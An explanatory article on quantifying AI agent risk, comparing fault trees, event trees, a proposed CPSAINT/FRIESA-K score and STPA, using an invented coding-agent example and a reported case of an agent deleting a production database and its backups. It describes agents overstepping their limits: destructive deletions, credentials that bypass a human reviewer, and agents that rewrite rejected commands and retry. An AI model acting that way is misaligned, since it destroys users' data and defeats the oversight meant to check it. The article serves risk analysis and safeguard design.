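# Estimating the risk of AI agents: failure-path models and observed incident rates

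## Two ways to estimate the risk of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and changing things outside itself. While a chatbot answers a prompt, an agent may read a bug report, edit the code, run the tests and update a database, with only occasional human checks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a similar definition, and its companion report on risk management identifies agents as a rapidly growing source of risk that also holds back their adoption. Agents have already caused losses. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a provider whose coding agent deleted production data, the live data on which a business runs. The provider separated its development and production databases only after the incident.

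There are two main ways to put a number on the risk of an AI agent. In a failure-path model, an analyst breaks a possible loss into the events and failed safeguards that would together produce it, estimates how likely each one is, and combines the estimates. Alternatively, the analyst can count how often things have gone wrong in a known amount of use and divide the count by that amount to get an incident rate.

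### Basic terms, and an example

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent in 120,000 sessions a year. The agent makes routine code edits in 90% of the sessions. In the other 10%, it runs database migrations, which change the structure of a live database or move its contents. A person must approve destructive commands, and the company keeps backups. The company wants to estimate the risk that the agent will delete production data that can't be recovered. The company and its figures are invented.

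The company's agent, with its tasks, permissions, safeguards and users, is one *deployment*. If a second company ran the same model with wider permissions and no backups, that would be a different deployment, and very likely a riskier one.

A *hazard* is a source of danger. In the example, it is an agent that can send commands to a live database. The risk from a hazard also depends on the safeguards against it. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates this with the ocean, which is the same hazard to everyone who crosses it but a great risk in a rowboat and a small one in a large liner. Kaplan and Garrick informally write risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains after the analyst has counted the safeguards.

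People who work on AI often blur this distinction when they discuss test results. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that most published attempts to estimate AI risk measure a model's capabilities. A capability is a source of risk, and a score for it can be an input to a risk estimate, but the score doesn't measure the likelihood or size of a loss.

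An *incident* is a harmful event, and somebody has to decide which events qualify. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, separates serious incidents from near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If the coding agent wipes a production table and an engineer restores it from a backup an hour later, this is a near miss for the loss defined above. An operations team that cares about downtime would probably log it as an incident. Two companies with identical agents can therefore report quite different numbers of incidents.

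*Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, measured in sessions, actions, miles or another suitable unit. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. The choice of unit affects the rate. If the agent can reach production data only during migrations, routine edits raise the number of sessions without adding any opportunity for the loss, so the rate per session will be misleadingly low.

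*Severity* is how much harm an incident does. One incident can do several kinds of harm, so severity need not be a single quantity. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives the example of a fire that causes $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and a loss of reputation. Similarly, a company that loses production data could have to rebuild it, lose some customers and perhaps face a lawsuit.

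### Risk as a set of triplets

For Kaplan and Garrick, to ask about a risk is to ask three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

For example, a warehouse might face three possible accidents, at most one of which happens in any year (these figures are also invented).

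| Scenario | Probability in a year | Damage | Probability × damage | Probability of this damage or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fire | 5% | €20,000 | €1,000 | 7.02% |
| Flood | 2% | €100,000 | €2,000 | 2.02% |
| Building burns down | 0.02% | €10 million | €2,000 | 0.02% |

The first three columns are the triplets. To get the last column, the analyst sorts the scenarios from least to most damage and adds up the probabilities from the bottom. Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of these sums against damage the risk curve. It shows the owner the chance of losing more than any given amount.

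A more familiar definition reduces risk to a single number, the expected loss. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, describes the common practice of calculating it by multiplying the probability of an undesired event by its consequences. For the warehouse, the products add up to €5,000 a year. Kaplan and Garrick consider this definition misleading because the expected loss is only the mean of the risk curve. A second warehouse that loses exactly €5,000 to petty theft every year has the same expected loss, but a fire will never ruin its owner. The mean is much more useful to an insurer with thousands of similar warehouses, since good and bad years largely cancel out.

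Frequency times severity, the usual way to report counted incidents, is the same kind of summary. If scenario *i* occurs with frequency fᵢ per session and does damage xᵢ, the overall frequency of incidents is f = Σfᵢ and their average severity is Σfᵢxᵢ / f. The product of the two, Σfᵢxᵢ, is the expected loss per session, and multiplying it by the number of sessions in a year gives the expected annual loss. An analyst with a full set of triplets can therefore always calculate frequency times severity, but cannot recover the triplets from the product. The product doesn't show which scenarios contributed to it or whether the loss comes from many small incidents or one very large one, and a company needs that information to decide whether to pay for better backups.

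The "how likely" part of the triplet can also mean more than one thing. Kaplan and Garrick reserve the word *frequency* for the measurable result of repeated trials and *probability* for a degree of confidence based on the evidence at hand. When a situation repeats but its true frequency is unknown, Kaplan recommends combining the two by giving a probability distribution over the possible frequencies. In his example, a hundred laboratory mice receive a low dose of some substance and none falls ill. The experimenter can be confident that the illness rate is not high, but has little idea how low it is, because telling one very low rate from another would take thousands of mice. Similarly, if an agent has run for some months without deleting anything important, its operators can be confident that the rate of such deletions is not high, but have little idea how low it is.

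### From causes and from counts

In one possible failure path for the coding example, the agent mistakes the production database for a test copy and issues a command to delete it. The reviewer approves the command, and the company then finds that its backup will not restore. A failure-path model has to estimate how likely each step is, taking into account that one failure may make another more likely.

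*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the nuclear and aerospace industries, and in particular to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study was the first to use fault trees and event trees on a large scale. A fault tree starts with the loss, known as the top event, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with an initial mishap and follows the possible sequences forward, branching at each safeguard that may hold or fail.

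Fault trees are a form of causal decomposition and belong with the failure-path models, because they calculate the risk of a loss from separate estimates for individual causes. Engineers call them "top-down", which can be confusing, but the term refers only to how the analyst draws the diagram, starting from the loss at the top.

An analyst can estimate an incident rate without knowing what caused the incidents. In Kaplan and Garrick's example of turbine trips (sudden shutdowns of a turbine) at a power plant, the basic evidence is the number of trips over a number of operating years. Not needing to know the causes is an advantage with AI agents, whose failures are often hard to explain even afterwards. The record also includes failures that nobody anticipated, as long as somebody noticed them.

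A failure-path model can include a loss that has never happened, but only if the analyst has thought of the path. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that the list of possible scenarios is infinite, that any analysis covers finitely many, and that the danger may lie in the rest. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and proposed adding an "other" category with its own probability. The evidence for that probability is that no unlisted scenario has occurred so far. This is good evidence after many years of operation at many plants, but much weaker evidence for an agent whose developer replaced the underlying model last month.

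Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, complain that existing methods supply only half of what is needed. In their account, some methods describe how a system fails but stop short of an estimate of residual risk that can transfer to other settings. Others produce an estimate but treat everything between the threat and the loss as a black box. (Their own proposal attaches a risk score to each failure path, though the scores are for comparison and do not correspond to money or physical harm.)

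This criticism is too strong if applied to all risk analysis. The Reactor Safety Study assigned probabilities to the events in its trees and used them to calculate a figure for the whole plant, so it gave both a mechanism and a magnitude. The criticism is fairer to work on AI, most of which, Touzet and colleagues also find, treats building scenarios and estimating risk as separate exercises. The nuclear method is also hard to apply to AI because it assumes that analysts can identify in advance the ways a system may fail. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption a poor fit for language models that operate in open-ended environments.

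An analyst can combine more than one kind of evidence. For the turbine, Kaplan and Garrick combine general knowledge of its design, the record of the plant in question and the records of similar plants, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The equivalents for an agent would be an analysis of how it could fail, its own incident record and the records of comparable deployments. Using the records of other deployments involves *transfer*, the use of an estimate made for one deployment as an estimate for another, and the analyst has to judge which deployments are similar enough.

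### Who needs the estimates

Zhao and colleagues say that insurers, certifiers, courts and the people who approve deployments need a stated loss, with evidence and uncertainty, before an agent acts. They make different decisions, so they need different figures. An insurer has to decide whether to cover an agent and at what premium, usually without a claims history. The deployer, meaning the organization that runs the agent and holds its logs, more often has to decide whether to make a change, such as installing a new model or a stricter rule for blocking commands. It needs to know how much the change would raise or lower the risk, preferably before the change goes live.

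For this purpose, Zhao and colleagues extend Kaplan and Garrick's triplets with a description of what the logs record and a description of which parts of the system may change. The first matters because if a log notes that a session ended in harm but not at which step, nobody can work out from it whether a stricter rule would have stopped the agent before the harm or after it. Collecting more logs of this kind would not help.

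Developers decide whether to release a model, and regulators decide whether to allow it. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with risk limits set in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

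The EU has partly made risk estimates a formal requirement. Companies that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice commit to "systemic risk modelling", which means specifying the pathways by which a risk could materialize, and to estimating the probability and severity of the harm. They may proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the assessment. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the Code to comply with legal obligations under the EU's AI Act, which the Commission was due to start enforcing on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

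Both the modelling and the estimation must use methods that are at least "state of the art". The Code's glossary describes this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, but does not name a method that would qualify. Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is. A signatory may give its estimate as a range of probabilities and a range of damages in euros, or as a rating such as "moderate" or "critical".

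The Code would not apply to the company with the coding agent in any case, because it covers only providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The chairs who drafted this part assumed that there would be only about 5 to 15 such providers. The risks it singles out are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A deployer that wants to know how likely its agent is to destroy the company's database has to choose its own method.

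## Fault trees and event trees

Fault trees, which work backwards from a loss to its causes, are older than the Reactor Safety Study. In *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, a guide for AI developers, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, dates the method to 1962, when engineers at Bell Laboratories used it to assess the safety of a missile launch control system. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US nuclear regulator, and *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) updated it for NASA.

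### Building a fault tree

The analyst begins by defining the top event, which for the software company is the permanent loss of production data after a command from the coding agent. If the top event were downtime, the company would need a different tree, because good backups would shorten the incident but wouldn't prevent it. CSIRO lists the limit of one top event per tree as a drawback of the method.

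The analyst then identifies the immediate causes of the top event, going back only one step at a time. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this the "Think Small" rule. Someone who jumped straight from the lost data to "the agent misread its instructions" would skip the safeguards in between. Here the immediate causes are a destructive command, a failure of the permission check (where a person must approve such commands), and backups that won't restore.

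Gates show how causes combine. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if any of them does. *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey by Ruijters and Stoelinga, also describes voting gates, which require a minimum number of failures. Its example is a computer with three memory units that keeps working if one fails but not if two do.

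The company's tree looks like this:

- Permanent loss of production data (AND)
  - The agent issues a destructive command
  - The permission check fails (OR)
    - The reviewer approves the command by mistake
    - The agent uses a credential, such as a key or password, that bypasses the reviewer
  - The backups fail

Basic events are the events that the analyst doesn't break down any further. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that analysts more often take a tree too deep than not deep enough. A valve has over a hundred parts, but there is little or no failure data on most of them, so it's usually better to treat the valve as one component. It's also usually better to treat the destructive command as one event than to divide it into the reasons an agent might have for issuing it, because the company can count the commands much more easily than the reasons.

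Under the "No Miracles" rule, the analyst must also assume that a component works normally if its normal working would let the failure continue. The company can't lower its risk estimate because its network might drop the connection just as the command goes out.

### Combining the probabilities

If the events below a gate are independent, the probability of the event above it is

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

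OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, an AND gate with input probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.012. An OR gate that combines this gate with another event of probability 0.1 has a probability of 1 − 0.988 × 0.9, or 0.1108.

Suppose the coding agent issues a destructive command in 0.001 of its sessions, averaged over routine edits and migrations. The permission check fails to stop 0.05 of these commands, and the backups fail in 0.02 of the cases in which the company needs them. If these failures are independent, the probability of a permanent loss in a session is

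0.001 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.000001

The probability of a loss is one in a million per session. With 120,000 sessions a year, the company should expect 0.12 losses a year, or about one every eight years.

The main attraction of the method is that it uses incident rates for fairly common events to estimate the rate of a rare one. Eight years is far too long to wait for a first data point, but the same company would see about 120 destructive commands a year, and about six of them would get past the check. It can count both, and it can test its backups by trying to restore them.

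The quality of the result depends on where the inputs come from. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank records of the same component in actual missions as the best source of failure data, followed by mission records of a similar component, various kinds of tests, and finally standard reliability handbooks. When a company's supplier replaces the model behind the agent, the company's own logs arguably become records of a similar component, the second-best source. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the uncertainty from applying data to a slightly different case can be much larger than the statistical uncertainty in the data.

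Errors in the inputs also build up. Fault-tree software usually describes an uncertain input with a lognormal distribution, which expresses error as a multiplying factor. If the three figures above are medians with independent errors, and each has a 90% chance of being right to within a factor of three, their product has a 90% chance of being right to within a factor of about 6.7. The estimate of 0.12 losses a year then becomes a range from about 0.02 to 0.8.

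### One cause, two failed safeguards

The larger problem is the assumption that the failures are independent. In a common-cause failure, a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three redundant components, such as pumps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if just 1% of failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as a manufacturing defect that inspectors missed, the chance rises to 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

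Suppose that in 10% of the coding agent's failed checks, the cause is a credential that bypasses the reviewer and also has the power to delete the backups. Once a check has failed, the probability of losing the backups is no longer 0.02 but

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118

The probability of a permanent loss in a session becomes 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.118, or 5.9 in a million, and the expected number of losses rises from 0.12 to 0.71 a year. If sessions are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a year rises from 11% to 51%.

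Minimal cut sets make the source of the increase easier to see. A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is necessary. In the original tree, both minimal cut sets had three events: a destructive command, a backup failure, and either a reviewer mistake or a bypass. The powerful credential reduces the set containing the bypass to two events, because the bypass now also causes the backups to fail.

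| Minimal cut set | Probability per session | Losses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Command, reviewer's mistake, backup failure | 0.001 × 0.045 × 0.02 = 0.9 in a million | 0.11 |
| Command, credential | 0.001 × 0.005 = 5 in a million | 0.60 |

Adding the probabilities of the cut sets gives the probability of the top event. The sum is exact here because a reviewer who never sees a command can't also approve it by mistake. In general, the sum counts overlaps more than once, so it is a good approximation only for rare events. Ruijters and Stoelinga give an example with ten independent cut sets, each with a probability of 0.1, where the sum is 1 but the true probability is 0.65.

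No algorithm can find a common cause that the analyst has left out of the tree. Ruijters and Stoelinga write that experts have to look through the cut sets for components that might fail together, a process they describe as quite informal. They also show that an analyst who draws a single event twice and treats the copies as independent gets the wrong probability. If both inputs to an AND gate are the same event, with a probability of 0.1, the result should be 0.1, but multiplying the inputs gives 0.01.

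The example is close to a real case. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS's founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he said that one call to the cloud provider could erase a storage volume without confirmation, that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and that tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach from one environment into another. An analyst who had multiplied the probability of the deletion by a separate probability of losing the backups would have badly underestimated the risk.

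### Event trees

An event tree runs forward from an initiating event and branches at each safeguard. The company's event tree for destructive commands, which happen 120 times a year, has four outcomes.

| What happens after the command | Times a year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The check stops it | 114 | No damage |
| The reviewer approves it, and the backups restore the data | 5.29 | Downtime |
| The reviewer approves it, and the backups fail | 0.11 | Permanent loss |
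| The credential bypasses the reviewer and deletes the backups | 0.60 | Permanent loss |

The permanent losses in the event tree add up to 0.71 a year, the same as in the fault tree. The event tree also includes the roughly five outages a year that the fault tree leaves out. It is closer to Kaplan and Garrick's set of triplets because each branch has its own likelihood and the analyst can attach a separate cost to it.

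The probability at each branch depends on what has already happened. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate this with a leak of hydrazine, a rocket fuel. The analyst needs the probability of a leak, the probability that it is large enough to explode *given* a leak, and the probability that it ignites *given* a large leak. Similarly, the company's tree uses 0.118, the probability of losing the backups *given* that the check has failed. A routine restore test would measure only the 0.02, because the test doesn't begin with a failed check.

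Analysts often use fault trees and event trees together. Touzet and colleagues describe the usual approach, which uses an event tree to model the sequence of events after the first mishap and a fault tree to estimate the probability that each safeguard in the sequence fails.

### Finding the most important safeguard

To see how much a safeguard matters, the analyst can recalculate the tree, first assuming that the safeguard never fails and then assuming that it always fails.

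| Safeguard | Losses a year if it never fails | Losses a year if it always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Backups | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| Limits on what credentials can do | 0.11 | 120 |

Stamatelatos and colleagues call the fall from the current figure (0.71) the *risk reduction worth* and the rise from it the *risk achievement worth*. The fall shows where an improvement would help most, and the rise shows which safeguards would be most harmful to neglect. Better backups would help this company little, but it would be a serious mistake to stop maintaining the ones it has.

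The ranking depends heavily on the common cause. In the tree with independent failures, perfect backups reduce the expected losses from 0.12 to zero, and a perfect reviewer reduces them to about 0.01, the part due to bypasses. When the credential can also delete the backups, either fix alone reduces the expected losses only from 0.71 to 0.60. Restricting the credential removes 85% of the risk and takes much less work than making the reviewer perfect.

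Results like this are common. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, less than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the top event's probability. Events also tend to differ in importance by orders of magnitude, so their ranking can stay the same despite fairly large errors in the data. A deployer who doesn't trust the figure of 0.71 may still have good reason to fix the credential first.

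### A failure-path model for agents: CPSAINT and FRIESA-K

Karim and colleagues propose a model that would let analysts describe very different agents in the same terms. It has two parts: CPSAINT, which describes the path along which a failure spreads, and FRIESA-K, which turns that path into a risk score.

CPSAINT divides a system into seven layers:

| Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Physical state (P) | The plant or hardware that the task depends on |
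| Sensors (S) | Sensing and the intake of signals |
| Data (D) | Stored information and the inputs to the model |
| Compute (C) | Computation and decisions |
| Actuators (A) | Movement, or any other action with side effects |
| Environment (E) | The outside world, including other parties |
| Time (T) | Timing and synchronization |

Each layer can fail in five ways: corruption, delay, omission, replay and "coupling abuse", which seems to mean the misuse of a connection between components. A failure path is an ordered list of steps, each naming a layer and a type of failure, and failures must be able to spread from each step to the next in the system being modelled. For the coding agent, a path might begin with a wrong address in a configuration file (data, corruption), continue with the agent mistaking the live database for a test copy (compute, corruption) and end with a destructive command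 over a live connection (actuators, coupling abuse). Karim and colleagues assume that an attacker starts the failure, but the notation works just as well for accidents.

The risk score for a path is

R = (F × Rᵢ × E × S × A) / K

F is the frequency of the threat, Rᵢ is how exposed the path is, E is how feasible it is to exploit, S is the severity of the final consequence and A is how much the damage spreads along the way. (E, S and A have a different meaning when they stand for layers.) K is the effectiveness of the controls. Factors that make an attack more likely or more harmful belong in the numerator, and those that make it harder or speed up recovery belong in K, so that analysts don't count the same thing twice.

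K is the most original part of the formula. Many risk scores include a rating for controls that comes from somebody's judgement. Karim and colleagues instead calculate it with a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves between a fixed set of states at given rates, and in which the next move depends only on the present state. The system can be safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered or catastrophic, and each of these conditions can be observable or unobservable. (They give the total as ten states, though six times two is twelve.) A system that enters a catastrophic state stays there. The analyst runs the chain for a chosen length of time, the horizon, once with the baseline policy and once with the controls. Then

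K = probability of catastrophe under the baseline policy / probability of catastrophe with the controls

If the controls halve the probability of a catastrophe within the horizon, K is 2. If they make no difference, K is 1.

Karim and colleagues add one further term, a penalty for the time that a system is likely to spend in a degraded state that nobody can observe, weighted by how much the organization cares about oversight. They keep this penalty separate from R because a system may be fairly safe from catastrophe and still be hard to audit.

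The model is applied to a warehouse robot that must stop before hitting something and to a bank's agent that processes loan documents. Both cases use a time horizon of 0.75 seconds.

| | Warehouse robot | Banking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Sensors, data, compute, time, actuators | Data, compute, time, environment |
| Probability of catastrophe, baseline | about 0.77 | about 0.30 |
| Probability of catastrophe, with controls | 0.506 | 0.223 |
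| K | 1.527 | 1.339 |
| Severity × amplification | 2.97 million | 1.125 million |
| Risk score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |
| 95th percentile of the score in 5,000 simulated runs | 6,766,279 | 2,348,066 |

(The baseline probabilities follow from multiplying K by the probability with controls.)

The controls cut the robot's probability of catastrophe by about a third and the banking agent's by about a quarter. Karim and colleagues also weaken the controls one at a time. The robot's score rises most when response or detection is weakened, and the banking agent's rises most when detection is weakened. These results are useful for deciding what to fix, but the time window of three-quarters of a second suits the robot much better than the bank, because a collision can happen in that time while a loan review takes far longer. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that the window is a narrow slice of the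 bank's operations, and they note that the penalty for poor observability is negligible over such a short time.

The robot's score is 2.65 times the banking agent's, mostly because of the default values that Karim and colleagues assigned to severity and amplification. The product of those two values is 2.64 times as large for the robot, and everything else in the formula, including the Markov chain, almost cancels out, so comparing the scores adds little to those assumptions.

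K also does not measure how likely a catastrophe is. A control that reduces the probability from 0.5 to 0.25 has the same K as one that reduces it from 0.0002 to 0.0001. The absolute level of risk has to come from the terms in the numerator, which the model treats as independent.

An analyst also cannot always find the combined K of several controls by multiplying their separate values. Karim and colleagues say that this works only if the effects are roughly separable, and in the coding agent example they are not. With no safeguards, every destructive command would cause a permanent loss. Review alone would let through 1 command in 20, so its K is 20. Backups alone would fail after about 1 command in 40, including cases in which the credential is used to delete them, so their K is about 40. The product is 800, but the combined K is only about 170 because the same credential can defeat both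 controls.

The paper's main theoretical result is a composition theorem. Under this theorem, if a path is valid, the analyst can give a value to each term in the numerator, and the Markov chain yields a well-defined K, then the path has a well-defined risk score and the formula has the same form in every domain. The proof consists of putting the values into the formula and observing that the result is a non-negative number. The proof is correct, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. The theorem doesn't show that the score is accurate, that two systems with the same score are equally dangerous, or that an analyst can add up the scores of different paths to get the risk of a whole system. It also covers only one path at a time, so it doesn't yet extend to several agents with overlapping controls.

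Karim and colleagues don't claim that the scores are calibrated, and they leave replacing the assigned values with measured ones to future work. So only the form of the equation carries over from the robot to the bank. A company that wanted to use the equation for a coding agent would have to estimate every value again from its own logs and tests, as it would for an ordinary fault tree.

### Objections

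Any tree may be missing a branch. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) doubt, as Jackson and colleagues do, that analysts can identify all of an LLM agent's failures in advance. Fault-tree analysts faced a similar problem long ago when they modelled human behavior. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that trees generally include a person's failure to act but leave out inappropriate actions, because it is hard to bound what somebody might do or estimate how likely it is. The most important event in the company's tree, deleting a database, is the kind of inappropriate action that the older method usually omitted. In experiments, people who looked at an incomplete tree also tended not to notice how much was missing.

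An analyst can count an event without listing the reasons for it. The figure of 0.001 covers every destructive command in the logs, whether the agent misread a file name or did something that nobody had thought of. Lists of reasons still help analysts decide which events to track. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) analysed 170 unsafe test runs by agents based on 12 models and attributed 143 of them to four main causes: weak reasoning about authority, susceptibility to pressure from attackers, misreading the context and insufficient thought about consequences. The other 27 runs had other causes, and the proportions in a company's real traffic could be quite different from those in automatically generated tests.

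Counting doesn't help with a missing route *around* the safeguards, however. If nobody knows that a credential can delete the backups, the logs will show nothing unusual until the backups are deleted. Somebody has to find such a route by checking what each credential can reach, which is ordinary security work that doesn't require probabilities. Missing branches can also make an estimate too high. Tom's Hardware reported that PocketOS's cloud provider eventually recovered the deleted data, apparently in full, after first indicating that it couldn't, so the incident was a near miss by the definition of the top event used here.

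Dependence between failures is an easier objection to address, because analysts can calculate how much it could matter. Bensalem and colleagues do this for an agent that is safe only if three layers of checks all hold: one on the plan, one on the conditions in which the agent acts and one on the execution. The chain rule of probability gives the exact probability that all three hold as the probability that the first holds, times the probability that the second holds given the first, times the probability that the third holds given both. Analysts can still calculate a lower limit when these conditional probabilities are unknown. If each layer holds with a probability of 99%, all three hold with a probability of at least 97%, however their failures are related.

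The limit is much looser for backup safeguards, which must all fail for a loss to occur. If the company knows only that its check fails 5% of the time and its backups 2% of the time, both could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 2% of destructive commands, giving an expected zero to 2.4 losses a year. Assuming the failures are independent gives 0.12, near the bottom of this range. To narrow the range, the company would have to investigate how the failures are connected. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks (diagrams of events with a conditional probability for each link) or copulas (functions that describe how variables move together without assuming that one causes the other).

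The remaining objection is that an AI agent isn't much like a valve. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that an agent can be excellent at one task and poor at a closely related one, that it may act differently under identical conditions, and that other agents typically accept its errors without question. Probabilities can describe random variation, but uneven performance is harder to handle. Suppose the company's reviewer misses 2% of the destructive commands in short scripts and 20% of those in long ones. If one destructive command in six comes from a long script, the average is 5%. If the share rises to a half, the average becomes 11%, even though neither the reviewer nor the agent has got worse at either kind of script. The company can give each kind of script its own branch, but then it has less data for each one.

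Agents also respond to the safeguards. If the reviewer rejects a command, the agent may rewrite it and try again. With five attempts and a 5% chance each time that the reviewer wrongly approves the command, the chance that at least one gets through is 23%. A standard fault tree can't contain loops, and CSIRO notes that it can hardly represent time. The simplest remedy is to measure the reviewer's error rate per session instead of per command, so that the figure includes repeated attempts. A Markov chain like the one in FRIESA-K could represent the attempts directly.

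Neither remedy works well against a person who is trying to defeat the safeguards. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which an attacker whose first 100 attempts fail can use what they learned in the 101st. The attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, so a success rate from the first 100 would underestimate the risk of an eventual breach. An analyst can raise the probability in the tree to allow for this, but past failures are a poor guide to how much to raise it.

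## STPA: finding unsafe control without assigning probabilities

An analyst who draws a fault tree looks for combinations of failures and can easily overlook a loss in which every component works as designed. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such losses in advance. It lists unsafe actions and their possible causes without assigning probabilities.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the Mars Polar Lander to illustrate the problem. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected landing. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In a less serious case, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with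 its engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries, the device disabled them, and nobody could drive them off.

Nancy Leveson explains such accidents with STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the people and machines in charge of a process don't keep it within safe limits. The reason can be a broken part, a missing requirement or a misleading instrument. Leveson and Thomas argue that analyzing a system part by part works only if the parts behave the same way separately as they do together, and if there are no feedback loops between them. An agent that rewrites a rejected command and tries again is in such a loop with its reviewer.

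### The four steps

The analyst begins with the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable, and then lists the hazards that could lead to them. STPA defines a hazard more narrowly than usual, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions and that the system never needs to be in. Aircraft are built to fly, so "aircraft in flight" isn't a hazard in this sense, even though an aircraft in flight could crash. For the same reason, the software company can't list "the agent can send commands to the live database", since migrations depend on it. It could list "a command deletes data that the company still needs" and "live data has no usable backup". Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint, for example that live data must always have a usable backup.

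The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Controllers send control actions down to what they control, and feedback comes back up. The company's structure has five controllers, with the database at the bottom.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| User (an engineer) | Gives the agent a task or stops it | The agent's progress reports |
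| Agent | Sends commands to the database | Query results and error messages |
| Permission service | Grants access and holds destructive commands for review | The reviewer's decisions and a list of live databases |
| Human reviewer | Approves or rejects the held commands | A summary of each command, written by the permission service |
| Backup system | Copies and restores data | Reports that a copy has finished |

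Drawing the table already shows that nobody is told whether a backup copy can be restored. The backup system reports only that the copy has finished.

In the third step, the analyst asks when each control action could be unsafe. An *unsafe control action* is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context, and there are four types.

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The backup system doesn't copy the live database before a migration | No usable backup |
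| Given | The reviewer approves a command to delete a table that holds live data | Deletion of needed data |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes an old table before it has finished copying the contents to a new one | Deletion of needed data |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The permission service leaves the agent's write access open after the migration has ended | Deletion of needed data |

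The context matters because the same action is usually safe in other contexts. Deleting an old table is a normal part of a migration and is unsafe only if the copying hasn't finished. STPA is a worst-case method, so an action stays on the list even if a safeguard would probably catch it. The agent's early deletion is listed despite the reviewer and the backups.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, but an analyst can still miss contexts in which an action is unsafe. Leveson also says that hazard analysis can find problems but can't prove that there are none, according to *All we can do is find problems* (2020), a Surfing Complexity blog post about one of her talks.

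The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about, and how a safe action might not be carried out properly. A controller may break down, follow a bad rule or receive an unsafe instruction from another controller. It may also have a wrong *process model*, which is its picture of the thing it controls. This step relies more on the analyst's imagination than the others do. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

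Suppose that at ten o'clock the agent asks to delete a table in a test database. The permission service writes a summary that describes the database as a test copy. At eleven, another team starts using the database for live customers. At noon, the reviewer reads the summary and approves the deletion. The agent asked for the right thing, the summary was accurate when the service wrote it, and the reviewer followed the procedure.

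A component fault tree would probably miss this scenario, because no component has failed. The company's tree does have an event for mistaken approvals, which would include the deletion if it appeared in the logs. But an analyst who saw only "reviewer's mistake" might recommend more training or a second reviewer, who would read the same summary. The STPA scenario points instead to checking the state of the database again just before the command runs.

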